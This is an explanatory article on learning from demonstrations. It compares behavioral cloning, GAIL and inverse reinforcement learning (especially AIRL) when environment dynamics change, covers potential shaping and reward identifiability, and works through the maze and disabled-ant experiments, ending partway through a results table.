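# Inverse reinforcement learning versus behavioral cloning when the environment's dynamics change: the experimental evidence

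## What are the two ways of learning from demonstrations, and what counts as changed dynamics?

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from recordings of an expert performing it. It is useful when people can show a behavior more easily than they can write rules for it. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, divide the field into two approaches. Behavioral cloning (BC) copies the demonstrator's behavior directly. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the objective behind the behavior, and the learner then optimizes that objective.

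If nothing changes after the demonstrations, both methods have much the same goal, which is to perform as well as the demonstrator. The difference between them matters when the dynamics change, for example when the robot loses a motor, a wall goes up, or the floor turns slippery. The copied behavior then responds to conditions that no longer hold, while the objective may still be a good one. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise describes imitation as enough where the demonstrations took place, and IRL as "crucial" once actions have different consequences.

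### States, actions and dynamics

Nearly all of this work describes a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). If the task is for a robot to cross a tiled room to its charger, each tile is a state, and the moves north, south, east and west are the actions. The dynamics are the transition probabilities T(s'|s, a), the chance of landing on tile s' after taking action a on tile s. On a dry floor, "east" moves the robot one tile east every time. On a polished floor, the robot might slide a tile too far in one try out of ten. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present tile and action, not on how the robot got there.

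The reward is a number attached to each step. Suppose the owner dislikes delay, and dislikes wheels on the rug more, so each bare tile gives −1, each rug tile −3, and the charger, where the trip ends, 0. A policy is a rule that gives the robot's action, or a probability for each action, on every tile. The return is the sum of the rewards along a trip, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t. Without discounting, a straight path over three bare tiles and three rug tiles has a return of −12, and a detour over eight bare tiles has a return of −8, so a competent demonstrator takes the detour.

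Reinforcement learning (RL) starts from a reward and finds a policy with a high return, typically by trial and error.

### Behavioral cloning

BC treats the demonstrations as a labeled dataset. Each record pairs a state with the action the demonstrator took there, and the learner fits a policy that makes those actions as probable as possible. Osa and colleagues name ALVINN, a driving system from Carnegie Mellon University, as one of the earliest successes. Its neural network, which had a single hidden layer of five units, turned camera images into driving actions and drove a vehicle across North America. Zare, Kebria and colleagues (2023) note in *A Survey of Imitation Learning* that BC needs no knowledge of the dynamics. It also needs no practice in the environment.

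Behavioral cloning's well-known weakness is compounding error. The learner trains only on states the demonstrator visited, so a small mistake can put it in a state for which it has no example. Its next action is then more likely to be wrong, and the errors accumulate.

How much this hurts performance depends on the task and the number of demonstrations. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) used BC to train policies for simulated robots from demonstrations of about 50 state-action pairs each. With enough data, BC did satisfactorily on four walking, running and hopping bodies. It never passed 60% of the expert's performance on a 3D humanoid, but it did excellently on a reaching task. The dynamics stayed the same in all of these tests. A cloned policy that does badly after a wall has moved may therefore have done badly before the move too, so its score in the original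 room is needed to tell whether the change made it worse.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) define the problem as extracting a reward function from observed optimal behavior. They identify the main difficulty as the large number of reward functions that fit any one policy. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal.

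The version of IRL behind most of the experiments comes from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They describe each path ζ by its feature counts f, for instance the number of bare tiles and rug tiles on it, and take the path's reward to be a weighted sum θ·f. Many distributions over paths match the demonstrator's average feature counts. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the greatest entropy, which expresses no preference among paths beyond what the counts require. It has the form

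P(ζ) = exp(θ·f) / Z(θ),

where Z(θ) makes the probabilities sum to one. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and a path becomes exponentially more likely as its reward rises. In the tiled room, on a dry floor with just the two routes, the detour is worth 4 more than the straight path, so the model makes it e⁴, or about 55, times as probable. The straight path keeps a small probability, which lets the model tolerate a demonstrator who is sometimes careless.

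The learner adjusts the weights θ to make the demonstrated paths as probable as possible. The gradient is the demonstrator's average feature counts minus the learner's expected feature counts. If both weights start at zero, the learner at first takes each route half the time and averages 5.5 bare tiles and 1.5 rug tiles, while the demonstrator averages about 7.9 and 0.05. Following the gradient therefore raises the weight on bare tiles and lowers the weight on rug tiles. The gradient reaches zero when the counts match.

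Matching the counts does not determine the weights, however. In this room the true weights (−1 for bare floor, −3 for rug) fit the counts perfectly, but so do +0.8 and 0, which reward bare floor and neither reward nor penalize the rug. Both sets put the detour 4 ahead. If a new wall lengthened the detour to fourteen tiles, a robot using the true weights would cross the rug, while one using the false weights would go round the wall. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) explain in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the maximum-entropy framework resolves which of many optimal policies produced the demonstrations, but not which of many rewards produced the policy.

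Computing the learner's expected counts also requires a model of the dynamics. A large environment has too many paths to list, so Ziebart and colleagues use two sweeps. One runs backward from the possible end states and computes the probability of each action. The other runs forward from the start and computes how often the learner would visit each state. Both sweeps use the transition probabilities, so from the beginning the calculation depends on facts about the source environment, where the demonstrations took place.

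The formula above is exact only when each action has one certain outcome. For random outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues used an approximation that assumes the randomness has a limited effect on behavior. Later work mostly uses a variant called maximum causal entropy IRL. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) calls it the most popular formulation of IRL. In this variant, the probability of an action grows exponentially with its value, which is the sum of the immediate reward, the expected later reward, and a bonus for keeping later choices random.

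### Generative adversarial imitation learning

IRL of this kind takes a lot of computation, since many algorithms solve a whole RL problem each time they adjust the reward. Ho and Ermon questioned the need to learn a reward function when the goal is usually just to act like the expert. They proved that running IRL with no restriction on the reward, and then RL on the learned reward, yields a policy whose occupancy measure equals the expert's. The occupancy measure is how often, with discounting, a policy reaches each state and takes each action there. A learner can therefore match the expert's occupancy measure directly, without learning a reward function.

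Their method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), alternates between training two networks. The first is a classifier that receives a state-action pair and estimates the probability D that it came from the learner and not from the expert. The second is the policy, which takes an RL step with log D as its cost and so moves toward pairs that the classifier rates as likely to be the expert's. Then the learner collects new trajectories and the cycle repeats. Across nine control tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of expert performance, and on the humanoid it equaled the expert with every dataset size Ho and Ermon tried. However, the policy needed about as much interaction with the environment as training an expert from the true reward.

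GAIL is in the same position as BC when the environment changes, because after training it leaves a policy but no reward worth optimizing elsewhere. Its classifier scores every move, as a reward function would, but the best possible classifier outputs the learner's occupancy of a state-action pair divided by the sum of the learner's and the expert's. Once GAIL has succeeded, the two occupancies are equal. The classifier's output, D, is then 0.5 for every state and action, as Fu and colleagues point out, so log D is the same on the rug as on bare floor. A classifier from earlier in training does carry a signal, but it separates the expert from the half-trained policy of that moment. Fu and colleagues developed adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) to fill this gap by giving the classifier a structure from which a reward can be read.

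The case for inferring a reward goes back to Ng and Russell, who hoped that rewards would transfer to new conditions better than policies do, because the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) cite the same hope in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, but they warn that the reward IRL recovers may not transfer, because more than one reward can explain the same optimal policy. For example, the recovered reward may be entangled, meaning that it partly encodes the source dynamics.

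### What changes between the two environments

Fu and colleagues formalize the change as two MDPs that share a reward and differ only in their transition probabilities, which are T in the source environment and T' in the target environment, where researchers test the learner. In practice, experimenters change T to T' by altering the agent's body, the obstacles or map, or the physics.

A change to the agent's body changes what its commands do. If one of the robot's wheels jams, "north" may move it along an arc, and an action that was right on a given tile is now wrong there, even though the owner's preferences about rugs haven't changed.

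Moving a wall changes which tiles connect to which. A whole new building is a much harder case, because it contains states missing from the demonstrations. The definition with a shared reward must then be loosened, because a reward stored as one number per tile has no values for the new tiles. A reward computed from features (rug, bare floor) still applies to any tile whose features the robot can observe. Outdoor robots and route planners depend on features for this reason. They use a cost map, which assigns a learned cost to each patch of ground or road segment, and a planner finds the lowest-cost path over it. Osa and colleagues mention a four-legged robot that learned the cost of footsteps from expert demonstrations, which let its footstep planner generalize to different terrains.

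Physics parameters include friction, mass, wind and how random an action's outcome is. The room can look the same after they change, so a copied policy receives the same input and outputs the same action, but the action has a different result. If the floor is polished, the tiles beside the rug become risky because the robot may slide onto it. The best route may now stay one tile away from the rug, even though the reward hasn't changed.

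Some experiments change other things as well. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* allows for a new discount factor, and *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) adds new starting states and new constraints on behavior. These changes don't alter T, but they can still make a copied policy fail, for instance when the robot starts in a corner the demonstrator never visited.

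### The standard experiment

Details vary, but most of the simulated experiments follow one outline.

1. Researchers pick a true reward and train an expert on it in the source environment. They record the expert's trajectories and hide the reward from the learner.
2. They train each learner on the recordings. BC and GAIL produce a policy. IRL produces a recovered reward, usually along with a policy for the source environment.
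3. They change the body, the map or the physics.
4. They run the old policy unchanged in the target environment, which is policy transfer, or they train or plan a new policy there on the recovered reward, which is re-optimization.
5. They score every resulting policy by the true reward in the target environment, beside an oracle, which is a policy trained there on the true reward itself.

Many papers report the result as suboptimality, the true return of the best policy minus the true return of the policy under test. In the room with the lengthened detour, the best route crosses the rug and scores −12. A copied policy that still followed the detour would score −14, a suboptimality of 2. Re-optimizing on the true weights gives a suboptimality of 0. Re-optimizing on the false weights (+0.8 and 0) sends the robot round the wall and gives 2, so with a poorly recovered reward, re-optimizing may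 do no better than copying. Copying the policy can do much worse. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* uses this method as a baseline in a worked example and finds that it can produce "quite meaningless behaviors" in the new environment, even when the starting state is the same.

A re-optimized policy can score badly because the reward is wrong or because the RL algorithm could not solve the new environment. If the oracle, trained with the same algorithm, does well, the reward is the more likely cause. Even then, the comparison may be unfair to the copied policy, which gets no practice in the target environment, whereas the re-optimized policy usually trains there.

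Step 5 has to change when the demonstrators are human, because nobody knows their true reward. Ziebart and colleagues, who learned route preferences from taxi drivers, instead measured how closely the predicted routes matched real trips withheld from training. A close match shows that the predictions agree with what the drivers did, which is weaker evidence about the reward than a high true return in a simulator.

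## Why can a reward that explains the demonstrations fail when the dynamics change?

In the tiled room, the false weights (+0.8 for bare floor, 0 for rug) explained the demonstrations as well as the true ones (−1 and −3), but misled the robot once a new wall lengthened the detour. The two sets of weights are related by potential shaping, which changes a reward without changing the optimal policy.

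### Potential shaping

Shaping begins with a potential Φ, which assigns a number to each state. Any numbers will do. The shaped reward for a step from s to s' is

r̂(s, a, s') = r(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s),

so a step toward higher potential earns a bonus and a step toward lower potential incurs a charge. Over a trip through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the added terms come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀),

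because every potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The term γ^T Φ(s_T) drops out as well. Either the trip ends in a terminal state, where the definition sets Φ to zero, or it goes on forever and γ^T shrinks toward zero. What remains is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the trip began. Every trip from the same start gains or loses the same amount, so the best one is still the best.

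Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) introduced this result in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. They also proved a converse, that any change to the reward other than shaping of this form or multiplication by a positive number may make a suboptimal policy look optimal, unless one knows more about the environment. The derivation above doesn't use the transition probabilities, so this form of shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged under any dynamics.

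The false weights failed because the learner stored a fixed bonus for each tile, and these bonuses add up to the same total on both routes only on the old map. Compared with the true weights, the false ones add 1.8 to each bare tile and 3 to each rug tile. On the old map, the detour over eight bare tiles gains 14.4, and so does the straight path over three bare and three rug tiles. If the robot can only follow the two routes forward, this is shaping with a potential that rises from −14.4 at the start to 0 at the charger. When the detour grows to fourteen tiles, its bonus rises to 25.2 while the straight path still gets 14.4, so the false weights favor the wrong route.

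### Why demonstrations cannot rule it out

One might hope that a large enough dataset, or a demonstrator who sometimes makes mistakes, would expose the shaping. A demonstrator who errs less often when errors are costly does reveal more than which action is best. In maximum causal entropy IRL, the probability of an action in state s is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), where Q is the action's long-run value. Shaping changes that value to

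Q̂(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

The shift is the same for every action available in s, so it cancels when the probabilities are normalized to sum to one. A shaped reward therefore predicts the same mistakes at the same rates as the original, and no number of demonstrations is enough to distinguish the two.

Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, gives this proof and adds the converse, which goes back to the economists Magnac and Thesmar. If two rewards defined on states and actions produce the same policy in a given environment, they differ only by shaping, with Φ(s') averaged over the possible next states. So shaping is the only ambiguity in such rewards if the model of the demonstrator's mistakes is right and the data are unlimited.

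Loosening the assumption about either the reward or the demonstrator increases the ambiguity. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show that a demonstrator who never errs reveals only which actions are optimal, not how much worse the others are. They identify a further ambiguity in rewards that depend on the next state.

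### Swapping two actions

In the smallest example of the problem, an agent in state A chooses between action L, which leads to a goal G, and action R, which leads to a dead end B. Entering G gives a reward of 1, entering B gives 0, and both end the episode. If Φ(A) = 1 and Φ(G) = Φ(B) = 0, the shaped reward is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 for L and 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 for R.

These two numbers are also the outputs of the advantage function, which subtracts the value of the best available action from the value of each action. L is the best action, so its advantage is 0, and R's is −1. L's value is 1 higher than R's under both the true and shaped rewards, so a maximum-entropy demonstrator would choose L about 73% of the time under either.

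Suppose an engineer rewires the controls so that L now leads to B and R leads to G. The agent's behavior then depends on how the learner stored the shaped reward.

| Shaped reward after the swap | Value for L | Value for R | Action chosen | True reward earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored by state and action | 0 | −1 | L | 0 |
| Stored by state, action and next state | −1 | 0 | R | 1 |

In the first row, the learner uses the old entry for "L in state A". In the second, it calculates the reward from the state the agent actually reaches, so taking R gives the reward of 1 for entering G.

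The failure in the first row also occurs without shaping, so the choice of potential does not cause it. An unshaped table of state-action rewards made in the source environment assigns 1 to L and 0 to R, and L still has the higher reward after the swap. The failure occurs because the table's rewards depend on the source transitions. The entry for L was correct because L led to G, but it stays the same when L no longer leads there.

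Fu and colleagues note that in a deterministic environment, where T(s, a) is the state that follows action a in state s, a learner can write a shaped reward as r(s, a) + γΦ(T(s, a)) − Φ(s). This reward takes only the state and action as inputs, but it contains T. Under new dynamics T', the shaping still uses the next state that T would have produced, so the Φ terms no longer cancel along a trajectory. Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, point out that a neural network can learn such a reward without being given T, by predicting the next state internally and building the shaping from that prediction.

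Fu and colleagues show that whenever AIRL's reward can be any function of states and actions, the reward at its optimum is log π(a|s), the logarithm of the demonstrator's probability of taking each action in a given state. This is the advantage function of a maximum-entropy demonstrator, and they describe it as heavily entangled.

The reward log π(a|s), where π is the demonstrator's policy, explains the demonstrations, but re-optimizing it just reproduces π, whatever the transitions are. In maximum-entropy RL, the value of a state is the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q) over its actions. If every state has value zero, then Q(s, a) is just the immediate reward, log π(a|s), and the value of each state is log Σ π(a|s) = log 1 = 0, as assumed. The resulting policy is π, which BC would have estimated directly, without IRL and a second round of RL. This agrees with a small test by Fu and colleagues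 in randomly generated environments, where a state-action reward did only marginally better than random behavior after the transitions changed.

### Disentangled rewards and the case for state-only rewards

Fu and colleagues call a recovered reward disentangled, with respect to the true reward and a set of dynamics, if it gives the same optimal policy as the true reward under every dynamics in the set. A reward may therefore be disentangled for every position of one wall and still fail when the controls are swapped. The definition requires the optimal policies to match exactly, though they mention that one could extend it to tolerate some suboptimality.

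Their Theorem 5.1 gives sufficient conditions for such a reward. It assumes that the true and learned rewards both depend only on the state, and that the learned reward explains the behavior in the source environment. If the source dynamics also satisfy a "decomposability condition", the learned reward is disentangled with respect to all dynamics.

The condition is that the dynamics are decomposable, meaning that every state is linked to every other. Two states are linked if some state, possibly one of the two, can lead to either of them in one step. Links also chain together, so if tile 1 is linked to tile 2 and tile 2 to tile 3, then tile 1 is linked to tile 3.

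The proof explains why links help. Two state-only rewards that explain the same behavior must differ by γE[Φ(s')] − Φ(s) for some potential Φ. This difference cannot depend on the action, because neither reward does, so the expected potential of the next state must be the same whichever action the agent takes. If every action has one certain outcome, all the states that can follow s must have the same potential. Follow the links and the potential is the same everywhere. A constant potential adds only a constant to the reward, which makes no difference in a task that never ends. (In a task that can end early, a constant paid at every step would make long trips more or less attractive, but there the potential is fixed at zero in the terminal state.)

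In the tiled room, which has no such links, the false weights failed even though they were state-only. Each tile along a route has just one successor, so the robot's only choice is at the fork, and the potential can rise tile by tile from there to the charger. If the robot could also stay where it was, each tile would be linked to the next and the false weights would no longer fit the demonstrations. A robot that received a reward of 0.8 for each step on bare floor would stay on a bare tile forever, whereas the demonstrator drove to the charger. Fu and colleagues suggest adding the option to stay put as one way to meet the condition.

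Theorem 5.1 as stated does not exclude random outcomes, but its proof is valid only when outcomes are certain, because it goes from successors with an equal average potential to successors with equal potentials. For example, in a world of three tiles, action C moves the agent from any tile to tile 1 or tile 2 with equal probability, and action D moves it to tile 3. All three tiles are linked. The true rewards for tiles 1, 2 and 3 are 0, 0 and 1. The false rewards −1, 1 and 1 explain the same behavior, since C has an expected reward of 0 and D a reward of 1 in both cases, and the agent has the same two options wherever it lands. If the dynamics change so that C always leads to tile 2, while D leads to tile 3 nine times in ten and to tile 1 otherwise, D is better under the true rewards, by 0.9 to 0, but C is better under the false ones, by 1 to 0.8. An agent that re-optimizes the false rewards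 therefore chooses C and earns a true reward of 0.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) propose a different fix in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They noticed that a three-state chain with two absorbing ends, which the agent can enter but never leave, meets the decomposability condition even though the potential can differ between the ends. They propose replacing that condition with the requirement that P − I have rank |S| − 1, where P is the matrix of transition probabilities under the optimal policy, I is the identity matrix and |S| is the number of states. Under this requirement, only a constant function of the state always equals its own expected value one step later. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the same condition for transfer.

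The coin example also meets the rank condition, yet the false rewards still fit. An optimal agent always moves to tile 3, so P − I has rank 2 with three tiles. Averaging over the optimal policy discards the comparison with the action the agent did not take, which contains the information about the reward. Kang states a requirement that does cover random outcomes: constants must be the only potentials whose expected next value is the same for every action. In the coin example, the potential 1, −1, 0 violates this requirement.

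Theorem 5.1 therefore applies mainly to deterministic environments in which the agent has enough choices. Gleave and Toyer assume determinism, among other things, when they prove that AIRL can recover a state-only reward. They caution that many environments are random or have states that are not sufficiently linked, and that AIRL may not reach the optimum that the proof applies to.

### Must a disentangled reward be state-only?

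Conversely, Fu and colleagues state in Theorem 5.2 that if the true reward depends only on the state, any reward r'(s, a, s') that is disentangled for all dynamics must also depend only on the state.

This claim is false as written. Suppose we add γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the true reward r(s), where the potential Φ varies from state to state. The resulting reward depends on the next state, so it is not state-only. But it has the same optimal policy as r(s) under all dynamics, as the derivation at the start of this section shows, so it meets the definition of disentangled. Skalse and colleagues likewise describe potential shaping on (s, a, s') as "widely known to preserve optimal policies in all MDPs".

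The appendix proof by Fu and colleagues supports a narrower claim than their theorem makes. In their example, an agent travels back and forth between a home state and two others, one good (+1) and one bad (−1). They use shaping to move each reward from the return journey to the outward one. The resulting reward depends only on the current state and action, with +1 for the action that leads to the good state and −1 for the action that leads to the bad one. When the two actions trade destinations, an agent maximizing this reward repeatedly goes to the bad state. If the +1 were instead attached to arriving in the good state, the agent would use the other action to get there. The counterexample rules out a reward that depends on the action, but the theorem extends the conclusion to rewards that depend on the next state.

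A narrower theorem does hold. If the true reward is state-only and the recovered reward is a function of the state and the action, then a disentangled recovered reward cannot depend on the action. Under dynamics in which every action has the same effect, all actions are equally good under the true reward, so they must be equally good under a disentangled reward too. *f-IRL* (2020), which presents another IRL method, nonetheless repeats the broader version as a theorem of its own.

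Given the error, learners that use the next state as an input could have disentangled rewards that are not state-only, but demonstrations do not lead them to those rewards. In the example with L and R, the second row of the table relied on values for reaching G by R and B by L, neither of which could happen before the swap. A learner free to choose any function of (s, a, s') could have given "R, arriving at G" a value of −5 and explained the demonstrations just as well, but it would then have chosen L after the swap.

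Skalse and colleagues call this freedom S'-redistribution. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines it as any difference between two rewards that leaves the expected reward unchanged. Impossible transitions can therefore have any reward. Where an action has several possible outcomes, the learner can also raise the reward for one and lower it for another, as long as the average stays the same. Skalse and colleagues prove that for every state and action whose transition probabilities have changed, a reward that fits the source data perfectly can have any expected value in the target environment. A learner may still do well if its network happens to generalize helpfully, but the demonstrations do not guarantee it.

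S'-redistribution is impossible if the reward cannot depend on the next state, and shaping is much more limited if the reward cannot depend on the action either. This is a better argument for state-only rewards than Theorem 5.2. Rewards that depend on more than the state can also be disentangled, but a learner with data from one environment cannot tell which ones are.

### What a state-only reward leaves out

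A state-only reward is limiting because many real preferences concern actions. A robot's owner may want it to spare its battery or avoid jerking its motors. If a gentle push and a violent one both bring the robot to the same tile, a state-only reward must rate them equally. Theorem 5.1 does not cover such a case, since it assumes that the true reward has no action costs. Luo and colleagues consider this assumption too strict to hold in all environments. Their method keeps the action as an input and trains the network to discard information that would help predict the next state.

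A state-only reward can lower performance even when nothing changes between training and testing. Fu and colleagues report that on Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, AIRL scored 891.9 with a state-only reward and 1839.8 when the reward could also depend on the action. The expert scored 1811.2. A penalty on large motor commands, common in simulated running tasks, might explain part of the gap, but they did not test this. On their other three tasks, the state-only version was only slightly worse.

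One way around the restriction is to enlarge the state. Skalse and colleagues note that a task whose reward depends on actions can be rewritten as an equivalent task with extra states, such as states that record the last action. A state-only reward can then penalize effort. They also warn that the learner may have no data about the extra states. In the two-action example, the source environment contains "G, reached by L" and "B, reached by R". After the swap, the agent can only reach "G, reached by R" or "B, reached by L", neither of which appears in the demonstrations.

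Economists who estimate preferences from choices usually solve the problem differently, by assuming that the reward for one action is known in every state. In a well-known model of bus maintenance, which Kang uses as an illustration, they assume that the cost of replacing an engine is known. This assumption removes the shaping ambiguity and lets the reward depend on actions, even when outcomes are random, but the method needs the source environment's transition probabilities.

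Even so, a reward that the data fully determine may not transfer. If the analyst knows that R has reward 0 in the source environment, they can infer from the demonstrations that L has reward 1. This estimate is correct in the source environment, but an agent that maximizes it after the swap still chooses L and reaches the dead end. The estimate would have transferred if the demonstrator had liked L for its own sake, for example because it took less effort, but the demonstrator wanted to reach G. Because L always leads to G in the source environment, the analyst cannot distinguish these motives using demonstrations from there, but could do so with demonstrations from a second environment where the controls are swapped.

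## What did the disabled-ant and shifted-maze experiments find?

Fu and colleagues used AIRL to test state-only rewards in small random environments, in a maze where they moved a wall, and on a four-legged robot whose front legs they disabled. Re-optimizing a state-only reward worked in all three, although on the robot it achieved only about 41% of the oracle's return. Rewards that also depended on the action did badly in all three, and a copied policy did badly in the maze and on the robot.

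### A classifier that contains the policy

AIRL grew out of a proposal that Chelsea Finn and colleagues made in 2016, which Fu and colleagues call GAN-GCL (generative adversarial network guided cost learning). Maximum-entropy IRL needs the normalizing sum Z over all possible paths, which nobody can compute for a robot with continuously varying joint angles. GAN-GCL replaces it with samples. A policy generates trajectories, and a classifier learns to separate them from the expert's. The classifier has a fixed form,

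D(τ) = exp(f(τ)) / (exp(f(τ)) + π(τ)),

where τ is a whole trajectory, f is a learned function, and π(τ) is the probability of the trajectory under the current policy. Here D is the estimated probability that the trajectory came from the expert, the reverse of the convention used for GAIL earlier. Only f has to be learned, since the learner can compute the policy's own probabilities and fill them in.

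The method needs no model of the transitions because it gets them by running the policy in the source environment. Gleave and Toyer note that the simple exponential formula suits this kind of approximation when the dynamics are unknown but deterministic.

Finn and colleagues had not implemented their proposal. When Fu and colleagues did, they found that judging whole trajectories gave noisy estimates and that the classifier easily overfitted. AIRL applies the same formula to single steps:

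D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a|s)).

Like GAIL's classifier, AIRL's outputs 0.5 everywhere at the end of training, but its formula gives 0.5 only if exp(f(s, a)) equals π(a|s). So f must equal log π(a|s), which is far from constant and can be recovered from the trained classifier.

Training repeats four steps.

1. Run the current policy in the source environment and record its trajectories.
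2. Train the classifier by logistic regression to separate the expert's steps from the policy's. Each expert step pushes f up in proportion to 1 − D, and each policy step pushes it down in proportion to D.
3. Give each of the policy's steps the reward log D − log(1 − D).
4. Improve the policy on that reward with an RL algorithm, then start again.

When D is close to 0.5, the two pushes in step 2 have equal weight. The update then raises f where the expert goes more often than the learner and lowers it where the learner goes more often, much as Ziebart and colleagues adjusted their weights by comparing feature counts.

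The reward in step 3 simplifies to f(s, a) − log π(a|s). The second part is a bonus for actions the policy rarely takes, so it keeps the policy from becoming more predictable than f requires. This is the maximum-entropy objective again. (In their background section, Fu and colleagues print the policy's reward for GAN-GCL with the sign reversed, but their algorithm and appendix have it the right way round.)

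### Separating the reward from the shaping

So far the method recovers log π(a|s), the entangled reward that only reproduces the old policy. To get something more useful, Fu and colleagues build f from two learned functions:

f(s, a, s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s).

The reward term is g, and the other two terms have the form of potential shaping, with h as the potential. After training, the learner keeps g and discards h.

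The shaping terms are needed because a state-only reward cannot fit the classifier on its own. If f were just g(s), every action in a state would get the same score, but the demonstrator prefers some actions to others. Adding h allows different scores for two actions that lead to different next states, without g having to account for the difference.

Fu and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the split comes out exactly right. The true reward must depend only on the state, the source environment must be deterministic and decomposable, and the classifier must reach its optimum. Then

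g(s) = r(s) + constant and h(s) = V(s) + constant,

where r is the true reward and V(s) is the value of state s, the return that the demonstrator can expect from there. At the optimum, f is the advantage, which in a deterministic environment is r(s) + γV(s') − V(s). Setting this equal to g(s) + γh(s') − h(s) and rearranging leaves γ[h(s') − V(s')] on one side and terms that depend only on s on the other. The difference h − V must therefore be the same at every state that can follow s. The links between states, which decomposability guarantees, then make it the same everywhere. If the difference is c, then g(s) = r(s) + (1 − γ)c.

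In the two-action example, suppose state G gives a reward of 1 on a final step that ends the episode, B gives 0 on its final step, A gives 0, and γ is 1. Then G has value 1, B has value 0, and, for a maximum-entropy demonstrator, A has value log(e¹ + e⁰), about 1.31. So f is 0 + 1 − 1.31 = −0.31 for action L and 0 + 0 − 1.31 = −1.31 for action R. These are the logarithms of 0.73 and 0.27, the rates at which the demonstrator chooses L and R. (They differ from the advantages of 0 and −1 given earlier because the maximum-entropy version subtracts this "soft" value, not the value of the best action.) The part to keep is g, which is 1 in G and 0 in the other two states. After an engineer swaps the controls, an agent that optimizes g takes R and reaches G.

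If g can also depend on the action, the split no longer determines g and h. The learner can set h to zero, g(A, L) to −0.31 and g(A, R) to −1.31, which brings back the entangled reward.

The potential h also reflects the source dynamics, because the value of a state depends on how easily the agent can reach the reward from it. Keeping h as a shaping term in the target environment would not change the best policy, but it would give the agent extra reward for moving along the old route, which might slow its learning of a new one.

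Computing f requires the actual next state. *Hybrid-AIRL* (2025) describes this as infeasible in many settings where the learner works from stored data or sees only part of the state, and where no faithful simulator exists. The paper therefore uses the state-action form as its baseline, which gives up the protection against entanglement.

Reusing a reward can also fail for a reason unrelated to shaping. Late in training the policy resembles the expert, so the classifier sees few bad steps and may stop giving them low scores. But a new policy that starts from scratch in the target environment takes those steps. Fu and colleagues added samples from the previous 20 iterations to the classifier's training data for both AIRL and GAN-GCL, but say this only somewhat reduces the problem.

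### Random environments

In the smallest experiment, Fu and colleagues randomly generated transition matrices for environments with 16 states and four actions. The agent always began in state 1. The true reward was 1 for any action taken in state 0 and 0 otherwise, so it depended only on the state. They computed policies by soft value iteration, which plans directly from the transition probabilities, so the difficulties of trial-and-error learning could not affect the results.

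AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant when it learned a state-only reward, and a shaped advantage function when it learned a state-action reward. A new transition matrix was then drawn, and planning was repeated with each learned reward. The state-only reward gave an optimal policy, while the state-action reward gave one only slightly better than choosing actions uniformly at random.

The poor second result would be expected from an agent that repeats the old policy. In state 7, for example, the demonstrator chose an action because it tended to lead toward state 0 under the old matrix. Under a newly drawn matrix, the same action leads somewhere unrelated, so the demonstrator's choices are no better than chance. Moving a wall or damaging a leg changes much less of the environment.

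The theory does not fully cover the state-only reward's good result. The convergence proof applies only to deterministic environments, and randomly drawn transition matrices would normally make outcomes uncertain. When outcomes are uncertain, no choice of g and h can make f equal log π(a|s) exactly, because two actions may lead to the same next state, and f then gives them the same score even though the demonstrator prefers one. Fu and colleagues describe f in such environments as a single-sample estimate of the advantage.

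Even so, the demonstrations probably contained enough information to determine the reward. Under Kang's condition for random outcomes, a potential can go undetected in a state-only reward only if, in each state, its expected next value is the same for every action. With 16 states and four actions, this gives 48 equations for 16 unknown potentials, and with random transition matrices the only solution is almost always a constant. The experiment also showed that AIRL's approximation was good enough to recover the reward in a small environment.

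### The moved wall and the disabled ant

In the two-dimensional maze, the agent was a point mass, a simulated dot with momentum, that had to get around a wall to reach a goal. During training, it had to pass the wall on the left. For the test, Fu and colleagues moved the wall to block that path, so the agent had to pass on the right.

The other test used the "ant", a simulated four-legged robot that learns to run in a fixed direction. Fu and colleagues trained it with all four legs, then disabled and shrank the front two. The intact ant had learned to run sideways, a gait that no longer worked.

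In both tasks, Fu and colleagues trained AIRL and GAN-GCL with state-only and state-action rewards, then used each recovered reward to train a policy in the target environment. They also ran the policy learned by GAIL in the target environment unchanged. All the reinforcement learning used trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how far the policy can move in one update. The scores below are returns under the true reward, averaged over five runs.

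| Learner | Inputs to the reward | Policy tested | Maze | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN-GCL | State and action | Re-optimized | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAN-GCL | State | Re-optimized | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| AIRL | State and action | Re-optimized | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL | State | Re-optimized | −8.82 | 130.3 |
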